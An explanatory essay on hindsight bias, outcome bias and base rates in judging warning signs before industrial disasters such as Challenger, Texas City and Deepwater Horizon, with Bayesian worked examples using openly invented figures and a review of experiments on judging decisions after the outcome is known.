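# Hindsight Bias and False Positives in Reading Corporate Warning Signs

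## The warning signs and the disasters they are read from

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. It is particularly relevant to industrial disasters. After an explosion or a crash, investigators and reporters search the responsible company's files and usually find that managers had been cutting costs, that work was behind schedule, or that employees had complained and nobody had done much about it. Warning signs like these are facts that someone could have observed before the accident and that people later take as evidence of increased danger.

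Warning signs that can look unmistakable in the record of a company like BP or Boeing may also have been present at companies that had no disaster. In 2004, BP's executives challenged their refineries to cut 25% from the next year's budgets, and in March 2005 explosions at the Texas City refinery killed people. A reader who finds that sequence damning has read the files of one company, and has read them because of those deaths. Hardly anyone has read the files of refineries where managers made a similar cut and nothing happened, because commissions investigate disasters. Without those files, the reader cannot tell whether the cut set Texas City apart from other refineries or was common at the time.

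### Four accidents

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after its launch from Florida on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets, and *What Caused the Challenger Disaster?* (Teitel, 2018) describes how the cold that morning made one malfunction. The best-known warning sign is the engineers' objections. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, at first advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, when the forecast for launch time was about 26. Its managers then withdrew the advice, but its engineers kept objecting. Concerns about the joint dated back at least to January 1978, when a NASA memo, also printed by the Commission, called proper sealing "mandatory to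 prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". NASA was also under schedule pressure because it was trying to reach 24 flights a year.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into a drum whose stack opened to the air, and erupted from the top. A pickup truck idling nearby ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or near work trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum. The main warning sign in this case is cost cutting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, pointed to a 25% cut in fixed spending that BP's chief executive ordered soon after the company acquired the refinery in 1999, and to a further 25% cut in 2004. It also cited production pressure and a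 2004 survey in which staff said they feared a catastrophe.

The *Deepwater Horizon* was a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, as the crew was finishing the well, oil and gas burst up through it and exploded. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil ran into the Gulf. Commentators usually pick out schedule pressure as the warning sign. The project was running late, at a cost to BP of about $1.5 million a day (Howell, 2010), and Mother Jones (2011) counted seven time-saving decisions among the nine risky ones listed by the presidential commission on the spill. Complaints are also cited as a sign. *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*, published by Oil Change International, quotes a letter from a congressional committee, which argued that BP had gone ahead despite warnings from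 its own personnel and its contractors.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, automatic flight-control software pushed the nose of the aircraft down against the pilots' efforts. *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, accuses Boeing of knowingly withholding information about the flaw from regulators. It treats the crashes as a case of profit trumping safety, with a lesson for AI companies. This general charge of commercial pressure is much vaguer than a 25% budget cut or a dated memo. The vagueness matters when looking for the same sign at another company, because almost every company wants to make a profit.

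### Two biases, base rates and false positives

People often use "hindsight bias" for two different mistakes. An everyday example shows the one that the term properly describes. Suppose a couple plan to marry in a garden. The forecast puts the chance of rain at one in ten, so they decide not to hire a tent. It rains, and one guest says that anybody could have seen it coming, since the sky was grey at breakfast. He is showing hindsight bias. At breakfast he too would have put the chance at one in ten, but he has raised his estimate because it rained.

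Another guest agrees that one in ten was the right figure and that nobody could have known better. She still thinks the couple made a bad decision, though she would have called it sensible if the afternoon had stayed dry. Her mistake is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the people deciding knew at the time. Unlike hindsight bias, which distorts an estimate of how likely something was, outcome bias distorts how we judge the people who decided, and it can do so even when the estimate is sound.

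Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both affect how someone reads the Texas City case. A reader may come to think that the explosion was clearly foreseeable in 2004. Or they may accept that it was unlikely in any given year, yet call BP's budget cut reckless when they would call the same cut prudent at a refinery that had no explosion. Good intentions offer little protection. *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) points out that people do not notice how knowing the outcome has changed their judgement.

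Hindsight bias is a reason to check the harsh verdict, but the verdict may well be right. From 2002 onwards, BP commissioned audits and studies that found serious safety problems at Texas City, and according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives in London saw them. A critic can therefore judge the budget decisions bad based on what the executives knew, without relying on the explosion.

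A grey sky at breakfast is a warning sign of rain, but its usefulness depends on how often grey mornings turn into rainy days. Judging that requires base rates. A base rate is how often something occurs in the whole population, such as the share of June mornings that are grey or the share of June days on which it rains. Suppose a June has 20 grey mornings and three days of rain, each of which began grey. Someone who looked back only at the rainy days would find a grey morning every time and might conclude that grey mornings reliably predict rain. But the other 17 grey mornings turned into dry days. Each of those is a false positive, a case in which the sign is present and the bad event does not follow.

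For companies, the relevant base rates are the share of all firms that show a warning sign, such as schedule pressure, cost cutting or failing to act on complaints, and the share that suffer a disaster. A false positive is a firm with the sign and no disaster. A sign's likelihood ratio is how often it appears at firms that go on to a disaster, divided by how often it appears at firms that do not. Someone who has read only accident reports cannot work out this ratio, because they have not seen how often the sign appears at firms without a disaster.

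The danger behind a false positive is often real. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that in almost all the start-ups of the Texas City unit since 2000, the tower had held abnormally high levels of liquid, and that operators had come to accept their departures from the written procedure as normal. None of those earlier start-ups ended in an explosion like the one in March 2005, so as predictions of an explosion on the day, the high levels were false positives. But the practice was dangerous throughout. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the accident under the former secretary of state James Baker, warned that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well. A count of false positives therefore measures how well a sign picks out the disasters to come, not how safe the other firms were.

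### Presence, cause and prediction

Arguments about warning signs tend to confuse three questions: whether the sign was there, whether it contributed to the accident, and whether an outsider, such as a regulator, a journalist or an investor, could have used it beforehand to judge that an accident was likely. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The third question, prediction, is the main concern from here on, but it is easily confused with the other two, so they need some attention first.

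Whether a warning sign was present can mostly be settled from documents. There is little dispute about Texas City, where the 1999 cut was an order from the top of the company. Macondo is harder because "cutting corners" is a claim about what people intended, not just about whether a decision saved time. The presidential commission did not make that claim. The commission's report described the decisions as time-saving "whether purposeful or not", in a passage that Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around* (2011) reproduces. Some weeks earlier, its chief counsel had said that workers did not cut corners on safety to save money, and Howell reported that other inquiries had alleged the opposite. Even the presence of a sign can therefore depend on wording, since "managers took the quicker option" and "managers sacrificed safety to the schedule" may describe the same events.

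Knowing the outcome also changes how the documents read. Four days before the blowout, Brett Cocales, a BP engineer who had disagreed with one of the company's decisions about the well, wrote in an e-mail, "who cares, it's done, end of story". *Commission won't be last word on Gulf oil spill* (2011) recounts that the commission used his words to underscore its central conclusion. The line is chilling now, but if the well had held, it would be the complaint of a man who had lost an argument at work, and nobody outside BP would have seen it. Anyone using such e-mails as a warning would need to know how many engineers write them about wells that never give trouble.

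The best evidence that a warning sign points to a cause is a chain of steps from the sign to the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board offered such a chain for Texas City. Cost had discouraged the refinery's officials from replacing the open drum with a flare system, which burns off escaping gas, and the Board determined that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. After the 1999 cut, the refinery also went from two control-board operators in that area to one, and in 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. BP rejected the Board's conclusion. A company spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB* noted that BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as root causes. The Board's account is more persuasive because the Board identified specific equipment and staffing that money would have changed, while BP's reply depends on what counts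 as a "root" cause.

Even if the Board was right that the cuts helped to cause the explosion, a person who knew about them in 2004 would not necessarily have had good reason to expect one. If most refineries were cutting budgets, and nearly all of them got through the next year without a disaster, then knowing about a cut would have given little reason to single out Texas City. A sign can also predict an accident without helping to cause it. Complaints seldom cause accidents, and the 1978 memo did no harm to any O-ring. It was valuable as a warning because the people who wrote it had test data on the joint and knew what the data meant.

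"Preventable" is easy to confuse with "predictable". The National Oil Spill Commission concluded that the loss of the Macondo well could have been prevented. That is a claim about what caused the blowout, which better management by the companies would almost certainly have averted. The commission also concluded that the failures were systematic enough to "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". This finding reflects badly on the industry, but it also implies that the blowout was harder to predict. If the weakness ran through the whole industry, an outsider who had spotted it in March 2010 would have had no reason to name Macondo over any other deepwater well. Four years before the commission reported, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel had similarly written that it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP. Neither body based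 its remark on a count of other companies with the same problems. The panel reviewed BP's refineries, and the commission generalized from the mistakes of three firms on one well.

*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, where managers oversaw the shuttle's boosters, summarises the Rogers Commission as finding that managers there and at Thiokol had failed to prevent "a predictable accident" in the loss of *Challenger*. How predictable it was depended on what the observer knew. Thiokol's engineers knew how the seals had behaved on earlier flights and what temperature was forecast, and they warned about one part on one morning. A newspaper reader who knew only that NASA was straining to keep to its schedule had much less to go on. That strain had lasted for some time and would have given the reader the same reason to expect a disaster on several earlier flights,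 yet every earlier shuttle mission had returned safely.

Reiman and Rollenhagen raise another difficulty in testing whether a sign predicts anything. It would be unethical to forecast an accident and then stand by to see whether it happens. When managers take a warning seriously, they repair the valve or postpone the launch, and no accident follows. Because their firm had the sign but no disaster, any later count includes it as a false positive, along with firms that ignored the same warning and were lucky.

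## How much a common sign can say about a rare disaster

Accident reports show what share of the firms that had a disaster had been cutting costs. A regulator deciding which refinery to inspect needs the reverse figure, the share of firms now cutting costs that will have a disaster. The two figures can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American death records. People aged 75 or over accounted for 57% of deaths in the United States in 2000, but only about 8% of people in that age group died that year.

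Bayes' rule is the formula for getting from one figure to the other. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A one-in-five chance, for instance, is odds of 1 to 4. For a warning sign, the rule is:

*odds of disaster given the sign = odds of disaster beforehand × likelihood ratio*

A warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally common at firms that have disasters and firms that don't, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of disaster. Even a sign with a high ratio can leave the odds low if they were tiny to begin with. Ignoring the initial odds is the base-rate fallacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to confusing how much a piece of evidence adds with how strong the total evidence is.

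### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 firms have a disaster in a given year, and that 90% of those firms were under schedule pressure beforehand, compared with 40% of the other firms. These numbers are invented, and finding the real ones would require counting actual firms. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 40, or 2.25. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 998 (about 0.0020) by 2.25 gives odds of about 0.0045. Learning that a firm is under schedule pressure therefore raises its estimated probability of disaster from 0.2% to about 0.45%.

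Counting firms gives the same answer and is easier to picture. Of 10,000 firms, 20 have a disaster, and 18 of those were under schedule pressure, as were 3,992 of the 9,980 others. A regulator who listed every firm under pressure would have 4,010 names. The list would include 90% of the firms that have a disaster, but more than 99% of the firms on it would not have one.

Because schedule pressure is so common, its absence is more informative than its presence. Only 2 of the 5,990 firms without it have a disaster, a risk of about 0.03%, or a sixth of the average.

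Better evidence from the accidents would not help much. Suppose all 20 disaster firms turned out to have been under pressure. The list would then have 4,012 names, and only 20 of them, or 0.5%, would be firms that had disasters. Even in this best case, the 40% of firms with the sign would have only two and a half times the average risk. In general, a sign found at a fraction *p* of all firms can multiply the average risk by at most 1/*p*. If 80% of firms are under schedule pressure, learning that a firm is under pressure can raise its estimated risk by no more than a quarter.

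A rarer sign can be far more informative. Suppose engineers at 30% of the disaster firms and 1% of the rest had refused in writing to approve a particular part. The likelihood ratio is now 30, and the risk for a firm with this sign rises to about 5.7%.

| Invented figures for 10,000 firms | Schedule pressure | Written refusal by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster firms with the sign | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
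| Other firms with the sign | 3,992 of 9,980 | about 100 of 9,980 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 30 |
| Risk if the sign is present | 0.45% | 5.7% |
| Risk if the sign is absent | 0.03% | 0.14% |

The written refusal was absent before 14 of the 20 disasters, and about 17 in every 18 firms that show it have no disaster that year. The Thiokol engineers' objections to launching *Challenger* in the cold look more like this sort of sign than NASA's crowded launch schedule does, but estimating how strongly they pointed to disaster would require a count of the objections that came before safe flights.

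### Several signs with one cause

Critics usually cite several signs, such as cost cutting, delays and employee complaints. Suppose each sign had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and the signs were independent of one another both among firms that had a disaster and among firms that didn't. The three ratios could then be multiplied to give about 11.4, which would put the risk at 2.2%, about five times the figure for one sign.

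The multiplication is valid only if, among firms that had a disaster, knowing that one sign was present does not change the chance that another was, and the same holds among firms that had none. Salinas and Stanford (2024) set out this condition in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*. Their example is Carol, who is more likely to be home after six and whose dog barks less when she is there. With no other evidence, the chance that she is home is 40%. It rises to 60% if we know only that it is after six, or only that the dog is quiet, and to 77% if we know both. Both pieces of evidence count in full because the dog's barking depends only on whether Carol is home, not on the time.

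Warning signs at a company are seldom independent. A firm that is short of money cuts its maintenance budget, the remaining staff fall behind, and some of them complain, so all three signs have the same cause. If they always appeared together, the second and third would add nothing to the first, and the risk would stay at 0.45%. In a less extreme case, all three might appear together at 80% of disaster firms and 30% of the others. The combined ratio would then be about 2.7 and the risk about 0.53%, far below 2.2%.

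Doctors have the same problem with symptoms. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a painful, swollen and red knee, where all three findings are aspects of one inflammation. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of a bacterial infection, researchers calculated that about 49 patients would test positive on all five tests if the tests were independent, but 69 did. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report suspect honey, suggests the cautious rule of counting only one of two findings when they are strongly correlated.

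That rule can be too cautious. If firms without a disaster often had one of the signs but hardly ever had all three, the combination would be stronger evidence than the multiplied ratios imply. To find out, somebody has to count how many of those firms had all three at once.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

In the invented example, the 20 accident reports would show only that 90% of disaster firms were under schedule pressure. That is consistent with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (if 40% of the other firms were under schedule pressure too), 1 (if 90% were), or 90 (if only 1% were).

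Social scientists call this problem selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed how it had affected research on economic growth. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and had concluded that controlling labour helped a country grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for labour repression, from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or state-controlled unions and the harshest treatment of workers). When she compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982, she found that slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a comparison of two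 variables leaves out too much, but the five successes had never been good evidence for it.

Her study also shows that the problem can return even when nobody chooses countries for their fast growth. When she looked only at East Asian countries, repression did seem to go with growth. Growth in the region was unusually high, so choosing countries by region had much the same effect as choosing them for fast growth. Comparing only companies that had been in the news for safety problems would risk a similar mistake.

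The opposite error is to study only the survivors. In *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argues that this can make risky practices look beneficial even when they have no effect on average performance.

 

Studying only the firms that survive can make a risky practice look profitable, because the firms it ruined are missing. Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn $10 million. Another 100 firms gamble, and half of them earn $20 million while the other half earn nothing and close. Both groups average $10 million, but a year later the only gamblers left to study are earning twice as much as the cautious firms. In an article on Denrell's research, Krakovsky (2004) reports an example he gives his students, that all successful executives brush their teeth. She also quotes him as saying that people call a decision visionary when it turns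 out well and reckless when it turns out badly. In the same way, thin staffing can be described as efficiency in a book about thriving firms and as negligence in an accident report.

Cases chosen by their outcome are still useful, and Geddes considers them ideal for working out in detail how something came about. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, for example, could trace the vapour at Texas City from the open drum to the idling truck without visiting safe refineries.

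Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, argues that cases where the outcome occurred are the right ones for testing whether a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome never happens without it. A researcher who suspects that schedule pressure is necessary for a disaster should look at disasters and check whether all of them involved it. Safe firms under pressure are irrelevant to that test, just as rooms that contain oxygen but aren't on fire don't show whether fire needs oxygen.

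The number of cases needed to show that a condition is necessary for an outcome depends on how common the condition is anyway. Dion starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the condition is necessary and that it is present only half the time. One case with the condition raises confidence in the first hypothesis to 67%, and five in a row raise it past 95%. If the second hypothesis is instead that the condition is present 90% of the time, passing 95% takes nearly 30 cases in a row. So if most large projects are under schedule pressure, four or five accident reports that all mention it are weak evidence that it is necessary for an accident.

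A dispute between Geddes and Dion over a theory of revolutions shows why predicting an event is harder than identifying a necessary condition for it. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had linked revolutions to foreign military threats. In Latin America, Geddes found seven defeats in war with no revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions with no recent defeat, and only one case, Bolivia, that fitted the theory. Dion replies that if Skocpol meant that a threat is necessary, only the two revolutions count against her, and a looser definition of "threat" might cover them. Geddes had already pointed out that a definition that loose would add dozens of threatened countries with no revolution. Dion is right that these countries would not weaken a claim about necessity, but they would make threats a poor basis for forecasting revolutions, because each one is a false positive.

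### What a case-control study adds

Epidemiologists often use case-control studies for rare diseases, and the design also suits disasters. The researcher checks for the sign in firms that had a disaster (the cases) and in a sample of firms from the same industry and period that did not (the controls). The firms are still chosen by outcome, but the sample includes both outcomes. With the invented figures, 18 of 20 cases and 32 of 80 controls would have been under schedule pressure. The researcher can divide 90% by 40% to get the likelihood ratio of 2.25, having examined 100 firms instead of 10,000.

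The rate of disasters has to come from outside the study, because the researcher chose to make a fifth of its firms disaster firms. Researchers usually report the odds ratio, here (18 × 48) ÷ (2 × 32), or 13.5. The website Bayesian Statistics notes that when an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which here is the risk of disaster among firms with the sign divided by the risk among firms without it. A newspaper could truthfully report that firms under schedule pressure were 13 times as likely to have a disaster, even though more than 99% of them had none.

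Searching one group of firms more thoroughly than the other can spoil the result, as can a poor choice of controls. After an explosion, investigators may spend months reading e-mails and interviewing staff, but a researcher may have little more than the annual report of a firm that had no accident. The sign will then seem rarer among the controls because nobody looked as hard, and the likelihood ratio will be too high. A fair study uses the same kinds of records for both groups, made before any accident, and gives them to readers who do not know which firms had accidents.

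### Firms that were in danger and lucky

A firm that had no disaster may still have been in danger, which is a serious objection to reading too much into false positives. In one version of the invented example, each of the 4,010 firms under schedule pressure has a 0.45% risk of disaster a year. In another, 900 of them are badly run and have a 2% risk, while the other 3,110 have none. Both versions lead us to expect 18 disasters a year, so one year's count isn't enough to distinguish them. In the second version, a firm under pressure has a 22% chance of being badly run, even though its chance of a disaster that year is 0.45%. About 880 of the false positives in that version were in real danger.

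One safe year is weak evidence that a firm is safe. A firm with the sign that ran a constant 0.45% annual risk for 30 years would have about a one-in-eight chance of at least one disaster, compared with about one in a hundred for a firm without the sign.

The objection shows that a false positive does not make a sign meaningless, but it does not show that any particular firm was in danger. Anyone can call a firm lucky once it has come through unharmed. Showing that it was in danger requires separate evidence, such as an inspection or a record of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not because of chance or a last safeguard. The abnormally high liquid levels in earlier start-ups at Texas City are evidence of this kind, but a budget cut alone is not.

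Luck also affects the firms that did have disasters. *Inference from Extreme Failure in Organizations*, by Maslach, Liu and Denrell, compares drivers' Saturday positions, a rough measure of skill, with their Sunday results in 405 Formula One races between 1996 and 2012. The drivers who did worst on Sunday were the most likely to lose their jobs, though they were not the least skilled on average. Oil refining is very different from motor racing, but there too the firm with the worst accident may not have the worst practices.

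### When a small rise in risk justifies action

A risk of 0.45% may still be well worth paying to reduce. Suppose a disaster would cost $20 billion. The expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $40 million a year at an average firm and about $90 million at a firm under schedule pressure. If a precaution costs $30 million a year and halves the risk, it would save the average firm $20 million a year in expected losses, which is less than it costs. It would save the firm under pressure $45 million, so schedule pressure can justify the precaution even though it is nearly useless for forecasting a disaster.

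This calculation already includes the false positives. If all 4,010 firms under pressure bought the precaution, they would spend about $120 billion a year and prevent an average of 9 disasters, saving $180 billion. The spending would be worthwhile even though almost all the firms would have been fine without the precaution.

Even when the stakes are this high, whether the precaution is worth buying depends heavily on base rates. If the likelihood ratio were 1.2 instead of 2.25, the expected loss at a firm under pressure would be about $48 million, and the precaution would save only $24 million, less than its price. The precaution also has to work, and if badly run firms tend to have both late projects and accidents, relaxing the schedule may cost a good deal and prevent nothing. If the precaution cost only $15 million, it would be worth buying even at the average firm, so a critic would not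 need the warning sign to argue for it.

Whether a precaution is worth its price is therefore a separate question from whether the firm is heading for disaster. At Texas City, the case for replacing the open drum with a flare depended on the flare's price, how much it would reduce the risk, and how many people the drum endangered. Nobody in 2004 had to expect an explosion the following March to make that case, and a company cannot rebut it by pointing out that an explosion was unlikely.

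## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

Anyone judging whether BP should have replaced the open drum at Texas City has to estimate how dangerous it looked in 2004, despite now knowing about the explosion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people can set that kind of knowledge aside. They usually give several groups the same account of a situation, change only the ending, and compare the groups' answers. Nobody can do this with Texas City because there is no version in which the start-up went smoothly.

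### The Gurkha war and its four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first well-known experiments of this kind in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes.

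One group read the passage with no ending. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence reporting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four read something false. Each group had about 20 students.

| Outcome of the war | Average probability, no ending given | Average probability among students told of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
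| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened, whether or not it really had. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Schedule pressure, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, raised the odds by about as much in the earlier invented example. Knowing the outcome can therefore distort an estimate about as much as a moderately informative warning sign should change it.

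That comparison is limited because Fischhoff tested no outcome as rare as a disaster at any one refinery in any one year. The students who read no ending gave his outcomes average probabilities between 6% and 44%. He found that telling people an outcome had happened raised its estimated odds more when it had seemed less likely, but that pattern may not extend to much rarer events.

Raising an estimate after hearing the result can be reasonable. Learning that the Gurkhas won tells someone about how well they fought, and that person could sensibly give them better odds in a similar war. Fischhoff's other two experiments address this objection. In one, 80 students read an ending and were told to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly better than the 10.8 points for students who had no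 such instruction. In the other, 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not. This second task is similar to that of a critic who says what BP's executives must have been able to see.

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact, worded identically in every booklet, was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated it 5.8, compared with 4.3 from those who read no ending and 4.1 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the ending therefore changes which facts seem to have mattered, as well as how likely the event seems. Someone looking for warning signs in a company's e-mails after a blowout is making the same kind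 of judgment about which facts mattered.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An employee who says after an accident that he always expected it may be sincere, but a dated memo written before the accident is much better evidence of what he expected.

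### Replications and the size of the effect

Fischhoff's groups were small, and later researchers have repeated his work with more people. They usually report the result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and a *d* of 0.5 means the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 69% of those who don't.

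FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) report the success in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, where they repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the ending. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgments about the future, which FORRT also records as a success. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the first experiment in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not.

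The other failure is a 2024 study by Pinto. Like the Brazilian study, it also tested whether depressive symptoms affect the bias, and it reports the main result in nearly the same words. The two may well describe the same participants, though nothing in the catalogue confirms this or rules it out. Until that is known, it would be unwise to count them as two independent failures.

| Study | Participants | *d* | People without the ending whom the average person with it exceeds |
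|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ignoring a known ending | 890 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues, judging the future | 608 | 0.40 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues, ignoring a known ending | 431 | 0.12 | 55% |

The Brazilian figure of 0.12 comes from an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons. Its published margin of error runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is odd because such intervals are normally centred on the estimate or close to it. Taken at face value, the result is a small bias in the usual direction, which separate comparisons between smaller groups could easily miss. It is still much smaller than what Chen and colleagues found with the same experiment, and the reason is unclear.

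Pooled results are a better guide than any one of these studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35, and called the effect small. Both averages may be somewhat too high, since journals are more likely to publish positive results and 83 of the 95 studies in the later review had been published.

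Guilbault and colleagues also found a larger bias with general-knowledge questions than with real events and case histories, so the average effect of 0.39 may overstate the bias in someone reading an accident file. The direction of the bias is well supported, but its typical size gives no reason to think that people call an accident foreseeable only because they know it happened.

### A bypass operation judged twice

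Hindsight bias changes people's estimates of how probable an outcome was. To isolate outcome bias, a researcher has to fix the probability, so that nobody can call the decision bad because the danger was greater than it looked. Baron and Hershey did this with medical decisions in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

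The decision looks sound on these figures, however the operation turns out. If patients who survive it live to 70 on average, surgery gives him an expected 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 years in pain without it.

Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, spread out among other cases, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The two ratings were equal in nearly half the pairs, and when they differed, the version with the good outcome usually got the higher rating.

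The students may have thought the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, about which the gambler could have had no private information. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, people rated his decision 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also gave a lower rating to the decision to take the $200 if they learned that the man would have won the gamble.

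*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one ending, as people usually do in life, so nobody could repeat a rating they had already given for the other ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient himself had made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90.

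Participants who read that the operation failed rated the physician's decision less favorably than those who read that it succeeded, but their average rating was still slightly approving. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without being told the outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

Some people showed the bias while rejecting it in principle. In this later study, 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, or probably should not, yet as a group they rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. They were a small minority. Most participants thought outcomes should count, although seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked in the original study said they should not. Much of the public may therefore judge by results on purpose, and reminding them to ignore the outcome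 means asking them to adopt a standard they don't hold.

### Floods, derailments and anaesthetics

The experiment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) resembles a decision at a refinery more closely than a bypass operation does, because it involves an organisation, a costly precaution and a written warning. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator to watch it in winter, when ice or a loose boat could lodge underneath and dam the river. An operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

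The researchers played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. In the foresight version, the students acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight version, the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. These students were to hold the city responsible only if, given what it knew at the time, the chance of a flood had been above 10%. The six witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both versions. One of them was an engineer who had described the danger of flooding in a memo and recommended that the city consider hiring an operator.

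Both groups saw the engineer's memo and the same other evidence, but only the hindsight group knew about the flood. In the foresight group, 24% thought the evidence justified the cost of hiring the operator. In the ordinary hindsight group, 58% held the city liable for negligence for not hiring the operator.

The gap alone does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the foresight group would have been too relaxed. The evidence in the experiment leaned towards the foresight majority, because the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also needed something to jam under the bridge. But the case was invented, and a real company's managers may have misjudged the danger.

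Some of the gap may also come from the setting, since a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. Participants who held the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at about 18% on average, close to the 16% given by those who chose to hire the operator. The researchers acknowledge that people may have decided on liability first and then picked a number to match. If so, both outcome bias and hindsight bias affected the results, and the experiment cannot separate them.

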